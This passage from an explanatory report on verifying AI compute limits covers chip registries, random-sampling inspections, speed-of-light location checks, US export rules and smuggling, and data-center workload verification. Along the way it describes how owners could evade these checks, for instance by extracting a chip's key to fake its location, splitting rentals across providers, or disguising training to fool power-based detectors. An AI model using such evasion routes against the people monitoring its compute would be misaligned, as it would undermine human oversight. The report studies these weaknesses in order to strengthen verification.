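| Scrapping | Owner, recycler, inspectors | That nobody can use the chip again | False certificates; reuse of parts from "broken" servers |

The record is strongest in the first two rows, where a few plants handle everything and a government could, in the worst case, halt production. It weakens from the sale onward, because each entry then depends on a larger and more varied group of companies, some of which may want to make a chip disappear from the record.

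### What a registry can show

A chip registry is a database that links each chip's serial number to an owner, a place and a status. The MIRI draft would create one covering every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes a similar design in Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a deal between the United States and China. Chip factories, buyers and data centers would register with the government and submit to inspections, and a buyer would need further permission to resell. The essay compares this to American controls on addictive medicines, under which factories and pharmacies register and account for their stock.

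A registry entry shows only what the chip's last holder reported, so someone has to check it in person. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could start immediately, with no new technology, by counting the chips in declared data centers and installing cameras to make sure none leave. The difficulty is political, since governments and companies would have to let the inspectors in.

Inspectors don't need to check every chip. If an owner has registered 10,000 chips in a data center and secretly moved 100 of them elsewhere, an inspector who asks to see about 290 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. If the owner moved only 16, the inspector must check about 1,700 for the same chance, and can always check every chip in the building if necessary. The calculation assumes that the owner can't bring the chips back in time, so visits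 have to come with little or no warning. It also assumes that inspectors can recognize a genuine chip. Anyone can copy a label, so inspectors would want to verify each chip's identity using its cryptographic key.

### Know-your-customer checks

Banks must find out who their customers are and who ultimately owns them. Know-your-customer rules for computing would put the same duty on firms that sell chips or rent out time on them. A seller needs to check who owns the buyer because a shell company in a permitted country can buy servers for a forbidden owner. A data center full of properly registered chips can also rent computing time to a customer on another continent, and the registry shows nothing unusual because no chip moves.

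*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a customer turned away by one cloud company can get around these checks by dividing the work among several others, in different countries if necessary. The paper describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which each provider would add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

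This would catch a determined customer only if providers pooled their totals. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI limit, takes 80 H100-years, or about 700,000 chip-hours. A customer could split that evenly among ten providers by renting one eight-chip server from each for a year, and no provider would have reason to find the order odd. At $2 per chip-hour, the whole run would cost $1.4 million, which would not raise suspicion either.

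### Locating a chip by the speed of light

A chip with a secret key can also help to show where it is. A server at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond and the signal has to travel both ways, so a reply that arrives after t milliseconds puts the chip within a distance of

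d ≤ (300 × t) / 2 = 150t kilometers.

If a server in Singapore challenges a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, and gets a valid reply after 6 milliseconds, the chip must be within 900 km of the server. A chip on Hainan, China's nearest large island, could not reply in less than 13 milliseconds, because the island is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look closer. Replies to several servers narrow the area further, because the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each server.

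In practice, the circles are larger than they need to be because signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables take detours, and each millisecond the chip spends on the signature adds 150 km to the radius. A verifier could shrink the circles by assuming fiber speed and using 100 km per millisecond, but someone with a faster microwave link could then cheat.

The method works best for telling which country a chip is in when the countries are far apart. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a chip that replied to a server in Hanoi within one millisecond could still be on either side of the border. The method is much worse at detecting a move across town. To place a chip within one kilometer, the server would have to account for the whole delay to within about 7 microseconds, which in practice requires a trusted device in or next to the building.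 A treaty that confines chips to declared facilities would need that device or an inspector, but an export control that depends only on whether a chip is in China often would not.

A slow reply does not prove that a chip has moved, since the network may be congested. A chip that is switched off or disconnected does not reply at all, and an inspector has to find out why. An inspector who knows where a chip is still does not know what it is computing or for whom.

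The most serious weakness, according to Scher and Thiergart, is that an owner could extract the key from a chip. The server measures the distance to whatever device holds the key, so if the owner puts it in an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur, that computer can answer every challenge while the chip works in Shenzhen. They conclude that location checks probably need better protection against tampering than current chips have. However, the method requires no site visits and can reveal only a chip's general area, which some owners would find easier to accept than inspections.

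### American export controls as a test

US restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China, in place since October 2022, show how some of these measures work against people with money and a reason to cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* observes that the controls depend on checking who uses a chip after it is sold and detecting when it is rerouted through a third country, but provide no way to do either. Several rules and bills from 2026 try to fill that gap.

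In January the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, partly relaxed the controls. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, which the agency previously expected to refuse. In return, exporters must provide much more information, including how the buyer screens its own customers and secures its building, and a list of any remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran or five other places. Independent American laboratories test samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than declared. For each product, the total computing performance exported to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. Buyers that rent out the chips need permission to give undisclosed users the weights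 of models trained on them.

In content, these conditions cover a substantial part of what Plan A would require, as Astral Codex Ten says, but they apply only to exporters who want this easier treatment for sales to China and Macau. Most of them also depend on what the buyer tells the exporter before the chips leave. The agency says it will routinely confirm this information by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but the rule sets no schedule of inspections and does not require chips to report their location. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) cites Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who doubted that officials could verify where the chips went or what they were used for there.

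A second rule, in force since 19 November, covers rented computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data center will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centers, foreign foundries and exporters must investigate who owns and controls their customers. The duty continues after the sale, so an operator that later takes on such customers also needs a license. Operators already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt.

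The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency considers diversion likely. American companies may ship to their own sites there without a license if the exporter reports it. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-center product unless they can show otherwise, and the new rule gives some designers fewer ways to rebut the presumption. This puts a check at the stage of the supply chain with the fewest companies, before anyone has sold the chip.

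"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores 990 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. In a year, that many chips could perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is close to the European threshold and nearly ten times the MIRI ban's threshold. The limit applies to a single data center or to several that share work as one system, so customers could stay below it by splitting their rentals among unconnected operators.

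The administration drafted a much broader system but withdrew it on 13 March. According to press leaks summarized in the Fudan article, the agency considered a worldwide rule with three tiers. Orders of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have needed only light review, and larger orders would have needed prior approval. Projects above 200,000 chips would have required security guarantees from the host government and investment in American AI. The article objects that such a system could send American officials into foreign data centers and show Washington where even small research institutes keep their servers. This is partly speculation about how the rule would have worked, but any country would have reason to resist a registry run by a rival, which is one argument for having an international body run it.

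Tracking after export may soon become compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that helps detect illegal diversion. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department one year to impose this requirement and lets it choose the method. The options include location signals, on-site audits and statements from the companies themselves, which differ greatly in strength. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill refers to "periodic" audits but does not require surprise visits. This matters for the sampling calculation above because an owner with notice could put the missing chips back before an audit.

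The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly questioned in March whether location signals are practical, calling the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him they could provide location tracking. Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account. Even if Foster is right, building a location check is easier than making it withstand an owner with a laboratory and months to work on the chip.

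The Chip Security Act is one of three chip measures that lawmakers have sought since the summer to attach to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December. The text came out five days later. According to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), the bill would require businesses to track their chips, and a former White House official said it would also ban exports of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. A further measure would press American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. As of 8 December, none of this was law, but the House could vote within days.

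### How many chips leak

Smuggled chips do not appear in trade statistics, and estimates of their number vary widely. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If each were as fast as an H100, 140,000 chips could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in three weeks. A working chip registry would have replaced this range with a list of missing serial numbers.

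Prosecutors have caught some of the smuggling. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas by a company near Houston and its owner, who had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, enough for a training run of 10^25 FLOP in two months. Prosecutors alleged that others in the network had used front companies as buyers and replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. To stop these purchases, sellers would have had to detect the front companies. A cryptographic identity would have allowed the chips to be identified even after they were relabeled.

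Export controls can work even if they leak, because their purpose is to limit a rival country's total computing power, and a leak of a few percent hardly affects that. A ban on dangerous training has much less room for error, especially if the threshold is low. One ordinary server with eight Blackwell chips, each more than twice as fast as an H100, already exceeds the MIRI limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Under that limit, smuggling on the scale of the Houston case could equip several hundred illegal clusters.

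The smuggling record is nevertheless weak evidence that stricter tracking must fail. The smugglers of 2024 faced no general registry or location checks, and they were supplying a country whose government opposed the controls. Under a treaty, China would help enforce the limits, so a dealer in Shenzhen would risk prosecution at home as well as abroad. The cases do show that large profits attract organized smuggling through ordinary commercial channels, and a worldwide ban would make untracked chips even more valuable.

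### What the unexplained chips mean

Epoch AI has used public information to try to work out who owns the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to particular companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming the owners and put about 3.4 million in a category for all other owners.

The 4.5 million chips are not all hidden, because the last category includes many small companies that operate openly but are not worth an analyst's time to list. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving something like a million chips unexplained. They treat that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A cluster near that limit is very unlikely, since one group would have to control nearly all the unexplained chips.

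But a ceiling of a million is still high for an enforcer, because one percent of it, 10,000 chips, is enough for a run as large as the one in California's law. The 15.7 million figure is also less certain than it seems. Epoch AI identified who owns those chips, but the data centers it has located hold only 15% of all chips, about three million. A company can own a chip on paper that it has rented out, moved or lost. Government investigators could demand invoices and delivery records that Epoch AI cannot see, so an official count would surely be more accurate, but no government has published one to show by how much.

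### Lower thresholds, more chipmakers and consumer hardware

Satellites cannot spot small data centers, but a chip's serial number is the same whether the chip sits in a cluster of 100,000 or of ten. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect tracking to remain effective as thresholds fall, with no particular size at which it stops working. Tracking does get harder, because inspectors must visit more owners and check more chips in each place, and a thief needs to divert fewer chips for a successful violation. These difficulties grow gradually, and an authority can offset them with more staff.

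This advantage applies only to chips that were tracked from the start. Every month without a registry adds chips that someone will later have to trace through paperwork or searches. If tracking began tomorrow, any of today's chips that remained untraced would lose importance only as they wore out or fell far behind newer ones. Algorithmic progress would slow that decline, because it lets an old chip do more.

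Tracking would become less effective if more companies made AI chips. Huawei already designs AI chips that SMIC, a Chinese foundry, produces, so a worldwide registry would need China's cooperation even if every TSMC customer took part. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that so few firms will control production only for a limited time, which may end before the more advanced monitoring technology is ready. Secret factories are a more distant concern, because a plant for frontier chips is currently too large and complex to hide. If thresholds fell so far that older and simpler chips were enough for a dangerous run, a secret plant would become feasible, though it would still be easier to find than the small data centers it supplied. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking the chipmaking machines as well.

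Consumer processors could let people evade the tracking system without any new factory, because nobody registers them. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, has about a fifth of an H100's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so around 80 of them match the 16 H100s of the MIRI limit on paper. In practice they would do much worse, since each card has less memory and much slower connections to the others. This makes a high threshold very hard to evade with consumer hardware. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that a frontier run would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which no one could assemble in secret. A low threshold would be much easier to evade, because a few hundred gaming cards fit in a warehouse and their buyer needs no license.

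Under Plan A, governments would act if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, which at present rates would happen in the mid-2030s. They would then cap output through tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they cannot train AI. Either measure would apply to a few manufacturers and not to the owners of phones and laptops. But the trigger does not account for decreases in the compute needed for a dangerous run. If that amount fell 500-fold, as it would in 2.7 years at Ho's best guess of 10-fold a year, the 5–10% would shrink to 0.01–0.02% even if production did not increase.

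## Checking what a known data center is computing

A chip registry can show that 10,000 chips are in a certain building, but not what they are computing. The same machines can answer customers' questions or train a forbidden model, and a visitor standing beside them would notice no difference. An inspector could find out by reading everything in their memory. The owner will object, because that memory holds model weights, customers' conversations and training methods that competitors want. Under a treaty, the inspector may also work for a rival state. If the inspector took home a better training method, the inspection would speed up algorithmic progress.

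Inspectors therefore have to establish that no forbidden training takes place while learning as little else as possible. They have an advantage, because a government that wants to keep the benefits of an agreement will cheat only if it can still appear honest. It would have to get past every check, since being caught once would expose it, and refusing an inspection would be grounds for suspicion.

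### Snapshots, records and re-execution

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a DeepMind language model, builds a full design on this assumption. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide its weights among many chips, and during training each chip holds part of the latest version. At random moments, the chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls it) would briefly pause the work, copy that part to the owner's storage, and compute a hash of it. A hash is a short code that anyone can recompute from the same data, and nobody can feasibly find different data that produces the same one. The inspector would receive the hash while the owner kept the weights.

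The owner must also keep a record of every training run, including the training data in order, the settings, and checkpoints (copies of the whole model saved during training). The inspector gets only hashes of this record too. When an inspector finds the hash of a snapshot on a chip, the owner has to produce the record of the run that led to it. A snapshot contains millions or billions of numbers, so it should be very hard to invent another run that ends in exactly the same numbers.

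To test the record, both sides take it to a small cluster that they trust and that has no connection to the outside world. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the inspector picks a few pairs of neighboring checkpoints, W(i) and W(i+k), and repeats only the k training steps between them. If the result is W′(i+k), the record passes when

‖W(i+k) − W′(i+k)‖ < ε.

The tolerance ε is needed because hardware may round the same calculation differently when it is repeated. Programs on the trusted cluster can then add up the compute or search the data for forbidden material, and report only whether the run broke a rule.

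Finally, the inspector needs a directory of the owner's chips and physical access to some of them. The inspector checks each selected chip's serial number, reads its stored hashes and looks for damage. Shavit assumes that someone with unlimited access to a chip can overcome its electronic protections, but probably not without leaving marks. Owners who don't want inspectors on site could send the selected chips to a neutral location.

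### How many chips to inspect

The random sampling that finds missing chips can also find chips that took part in a forbidden run. Suppose a fraction f of an owner's chips did so, and an inspector examines n chips. Each choice misses the run with probability 1 − f, so the chance of finding at least one of its chips is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

If the run used 1% of the chips, a 95% chance of inspecting at least one of them requires 0.99^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298. About 300 inspections are enough whether the owner has 100,000 chips or a million. For a run on 0.1% of the chips, the number is about 3,000.

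As in the search for missing chips, the inspector must choose chips at random and give the owner no time to react. The inspector must also know of every chip, and each chip in the run must hold evidence that the inspector will recognize. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, as Shavit proposes, about 5% of chips would have no snapshot after a month, which raises the number of inspections needed from 298 to 314. Early snapshots don't prove a violation, because a run is legal until it passes the threshold. Shavit therefore promises to catch only runs that reach twice the threshold, though an authority could compensate by setting its own trigger at half the legal limit.

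A training run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger stock of chips, so catching it takes more inspections. The table gives Shavit's figures for the inspections needed each year to catch a run within 30 days with 90% probability.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Owner with 100,000 H100s | Owner with 10 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 10^25 | 771 | 77,200 |
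| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

For a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimated that catching runs of 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. At the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same calculation gives about 2,300 inspectors, which a coalition of large states could easily afford. At 10^22 FLOP, where supervision begins under that draft, inspectors would have to examine every chip about twice a month. Random inspection therefore becomes impractical somewhere between 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP, even if the location of every chip is known.

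### What has changed since 2023

Shavit presented the design as a set of problems to solve, the hardest of which was proving that a training record is genuine. Other researchers had already fooled earlier versions of the re-execution test, and nobody had proved that a convincing forgery would always take more effort than it was worth. There was also no reliable way to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so some chips would have had to be exempt.

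Re-execution has since become more practical. Under the protocol in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a company divides training into recorded blocks, and its customers re-run some of them inside secure enclaves, sealed-off parts of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read. Matching hashes show that nobody has changed the recorded data, and matching numbers, within a tolerance, show that the calculation was correct. Blocks can be checked independently, so many machines can share the work. But the protocol protects customers against a dishonest company, and a state would be a much stronger opponent.

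Much of the newer work has moved from firmware to devices outside the chip, which inspectors could add to existing data centers. The table compares the main methods.

| Method | What it can prove | What it reveals | Readiness, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting for chip-hours | Declared jobs add up to the site's capacity | Size, user and purpose of each job | Companies could start now; auditing against cheats is unproven |
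| Re-running declared work | Sampled jobs were what the owner declared | Little more than pass or fail, if the sealed room works | Pilot systems |
| Measuring power | A chip is training, running a model or doing other work | The type of work, possibly more | Laboratory tests on single chips |
| Limiting links | Separate groups of chips cannot easily train together | Almost nothing | Simple equipment; effect on large runs uncertain |
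| Rules built into hardware | A chip runs only approved software | Depends on the design | Some parts exist; not secure against states |
| Resident inspectors | Recorded jobs and staff activity follow the rules | Nearly everything | Possible now, if governments agree |

### Accounting for every chip-hour

A data center with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the owner declares every job and the jobs add up to that total, no time is left for an undeclared one. The sum has to be accurate, because one percent of the total is 72,000 chip-hours, enough for 10^23 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit for further training of an existing model.

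The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the split of compute between training and inference among what states can verify now or soon. Cloud companies can already see a good deal about their customers' jobs from the outside. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that, under realistic assumptions about what a provider can see, it could probably notice customers who split or reshape jobs to stay below a legal threshold.

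*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) contains the most detailed accounting plan. It proposes slowing AI development by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable. The plan does not depend on the size of any single training run. In its illustration, a company that now devotes 66% of its compute to such research would reduce this to 20% and use 51% to serve customers.

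A company would first log every job's chip-hours, chip type, time and user. It would also log the code and data for research jobs, and the model and amount of text for inference. It would then convert the chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimate how much of its hardware was idle. AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Research that improves both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities work, because otherwise almost anything would qualify as safety work.

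The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and any discrepancies that a third-party auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. By the sampling formula, if 10% of the compute outside that category were mislabeled, 30 draws would include a mislabeled project 96% of the time. If only 1% were mislabeled, the chance would be 26%. The auditor would verify the whole disclosure. Dean and Larsen would first put these reports in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later move them to a channel with real liability, such as financial filings.

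They do not think this basic version could verify a slowdown, because companies under pressure would look for loopholes. They worry most about misclassified research and compute outside the company's own accounts. They think additional audit measures could keep the error at about 6% even if a company tried hard to mislead.

An error of 6% would be small enough to confirm a cut from 66% to 20%, but far too large to rule out a forbidden training run. If the error is a share of total compute, then at the largest known data center, which is as fast as 1.5 million H100s, it equals the compute of 90,000 H100s, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Compute accounting is therefore much better suited to verifying an agreement about the pace of research than a ban on single runs.

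Classifying the jobs may cause more disputes than counting them. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define capabilities work precisely. The Institute for Progress proposes a conditional version of pacing in which experts first specify which automated AI research activities are dangerous and at what level. Companies would get incentives to move resources out of those activities only after the activities reached that level. This narrows the category, but somebody must still decide which jobs belong in it.

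### Recording traffic and re-running the work

An inspector can avoid relying on the owner's logs by recording the data that enters and leaves the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device for the cables that connect a data center to the outside. The device computes hashes of all the traffic and sends them to the inspector, while the owner stores the traffic itself. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the owner must produce the matching data and show that declared work accounts for it. If the owner misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 of these random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing it, regardless of the total amount of traffic.

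The device also removes timing patterns and spare fields in which someone could hide a message. It is meant to keep the results of a secret computation from leaving the building, though it does not stop the computation itself. That protection depends on guards and sensors to make sure nothing bypasses the cables. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

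The next step is to re-run the work without giving either side the other's secrets. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, suggests a sealed room on the owner's premises. The owner and the inspector each install computers that they trust, and both sets repeat the sampled job and check it against the hashes. A result leaves the room only if the two sets agree, and it travels over an optical line that both sides can watch. Normally the result is only that the sample passed.

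The duplication is necessary because rival states have no good way to trust the same chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a processor by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, which adds no circuits for an inspector to find. Nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Cankaya therefore limits the shared parts to components like glass fiber splitters, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. The aim is a system that can be installed within weeks or months for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

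A failed check could result from a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, so it would not prove that anyone had cheated. The agreement would collapse if inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, but excusing them all would let parties cheat without consequence. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms and agree in advance on how to investigate them. How much an investigation may reveal is still an open question.

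A newer alternative, the zero-knowledge proof, needs no sealed room. The owner proves mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret data in it. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described the best such proofs for language models as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system for proving that a reply came from a particular model. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that it handles a model with 400 billion parameters at 110 tokens (words or parts of words) per second on one H100 chip. An inspector who samples replies would need proofs for only a tiny fraction of them, so even a much slower system might be fast enough.

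Anthropic mentions checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI as one possible use of FlashProve. But FlashProve covers inference, and a valid proof about one reply doesn't show what the other chips were doing, so the owner still has to account for all of them.

For now, these methods are better suited to an agreement that allows inference and bans all training. Lui (2026) warns in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* against putting most of the effort into verifying that kind of agreement. Checking that permitted training stays within its limits is arguably harder, but without it governments would have to forbid training they might want to allow. The MIRI draft needs both kinds of check, because it permits supervised training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

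### Measuring power

Training and inference produce different patterns in a chip's electricity use. During training, the chip updates the model's weights after each batch of data, and this step draws power in a different pattern from the calculations before it. Inference has no such step. A chip can report its own power use, but the owner could falsify the report because the owner's software reads it. An inspector would do better with a separate sensor around the power cable.

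Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested such a sensor on an Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier told training, inference and other computing apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. They then disguised the training in four ways, which made it 28% to 69% slower. They tested the classifier on each disguise after giving it examples of only the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth it detected 48% to 88%, depending on the model, and an additional rule raised this to at least 98%.

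Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, gave a detector only examples of permitted work and had it flag anything else, which matters because inspectors cannot collect examples of every way training might be disguised in the future. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training under five disguises. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

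One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. But if every chip in a 10,000-chip data center produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would face more than 1,100 an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips or use alarms only to choose which jobs to re-run. Kimpson found that if the initial recording of "permitted" work contains training, the detector may miss later training without giving any sign of a fault.

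Both studies measured single chips, and the models in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests had at most 21 billion parameters. Nobody knows yet how well the results carry over to other hardware or to frontier training. Using the sensors also requires physical access and probably continuous guarding. Data center owners have reason to be cautious, because researchers have used similar physical signals to recover the design and weights of neural networks. A sensor would therefore have to transmit its result and keep the raw measurements private.

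### Slower links and rules inside the chip

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical, without looking at the work, by removing the fast network between groups of chips and capping the speed of the remaining links. When many chips train one model together, they constantly exchange updates to its weights. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full update is about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. Sending it over a link that carries 10 megabytes per second would take 28 hours, and a training run needs many thousands of updates. The same link could carry 50,000 tokens of chatbot output per second at the 200 bytes per token that Cankaya and colleagues assume. The cap would therefore leave text services almost unaffected, though video would need more capacity.

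The owner reveals almost nothing under this arrangement, but an inspector learns little beyond the state of the cables. It is also hard to estimate how much protection the link limits provide, because developers have training methods that exchange smaller updates less often, and few people have tried them at frontier scale over such slow links. Chips inside one group can still train together at full speed. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips, each more than twice as fast as an H100, could reach 10^24 FLOP in under seven months but would need about 55 years to reach 10^26. Link limits are therefore far more useful for enforcing a high threshold than the one in the MIRI draft.

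Hardware-enabled mechanisms build enforcement into the chip. A chip could be designed to run only software with an approved digital signature, to log its own activity, as in Shavit's design, or to report its location. Nvidia has already used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. Recent data-center chips also offer confidential computing, which hides data from the machine's operator and lets a customer confirm which software is running.

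If rules built into chips were secure, they would work as well in a cupboard as in a guarded data center. They would be especially valuable as dangerous runs move to smaller sites, where nobody can afford a permanent inspector. But the owner of a small site also has unsupervised access to the chips for as long as it takes to break the protection. Older chips lack some of the necessary features, and a government might suspect the manufacturer of working for a rival state. Cankaya advises researchers to put much less effort into chips that two rival states could both trust. Built-in rules look more promising against companies and criminals than against states.

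### Inspectors who stay

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that governments could verify a slowdown without waiting for privacy-preserving tools. It proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would work beside the staff and could read, but not change, the companies' messages, code, work logs and records of chip use. Most AI companies already record all this for their own purposes, and the inspectors could use AI systems to search it for violations.

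Such inspectors could enforce rules that a power sensor could not, because they could see which abilities a company was trying to improve during post-training, how long AI agents worked without supervision and how much compute went into automated research. This is a considerable advantage now that total training compute is a poorer guide to how dangerous a model is.

The drawback is that the inspectors would learn nearly everything. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can steal these secrets anyway, through hackers, bribed employees and staff who change jobs. That is a fair point about research ideas, which spread easily, but it is less convincing for military projects, or for governments that think their security is better than their rivals'. Legal access to everything would also be quicker and more complete than espionage.

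As a precedent, Choussat and Khoja cite the American and Russian inspectors who visited each other's bases for more than two decades to count warheads. An AI chip is harder to judge than a warhead, because changing its software changes what it does without leaving a visible trace. Inspectors would depend heavily on records from the company's systems, and a government working with the company might keep a project out of those records. Choussat and Khoja accept that their plan also needs an independent count of chips. Resident inspectors would be more effective with sensors and traffic recorders, but they could start work before those devices were ready.

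### The July letter and the prototypes

On 28 July 2026, staff at the leading AI companies asked the US government to support the development of such tools. The 1,134 signatories included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They wanted an international effort to make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, so that governments could slow it if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message, according to Choussat and Khoja.

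The field is still small. In May, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) brought together just over 100 researchers and engineers. In August, TIME's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a small group of engineers working on verification in data centers. Amodo, a firm in the field, describes its work in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. It is building a pilot system that records network traffic and re-runs work on a rack of H200s, and has separate projects on power measurement and on proving that a machine's memory is empty. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

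Those published failures should be better evidence than the developers' own tests, since Amodo and Lucid both have an interest in the field's success. A rack is also very different from a site with 100,000 chips run by a hostile government. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that adding measures to existing data centers might take about a year, and adding sturdier features to the chips about two. These are guesses, but they are consistent with a field that has working components and no complete system.

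### Switching the chips off

Until verification tools are ready, governments can use the cruder method of shutting data centers down. Inspectors can confirm that a building is off by checking its electricity supply and sealing its connections, without knowing anything about the owner's models. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and monitoring them with inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would then let the data centers reopen.

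A shutdown also stops harmless work, such as serving customers, which takes 19% of compute in Dean and Larsen's example of a company without pacing. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, closing a data center with 1.5 million H100s would waste about $26 billion worth of computing a year. Shutting down the roughly 20 million AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide would waste around $350 billion worth a year. These estimates are rough, because the chips differ in speed and the totals leave out the losses of businesses that depend on AI services.

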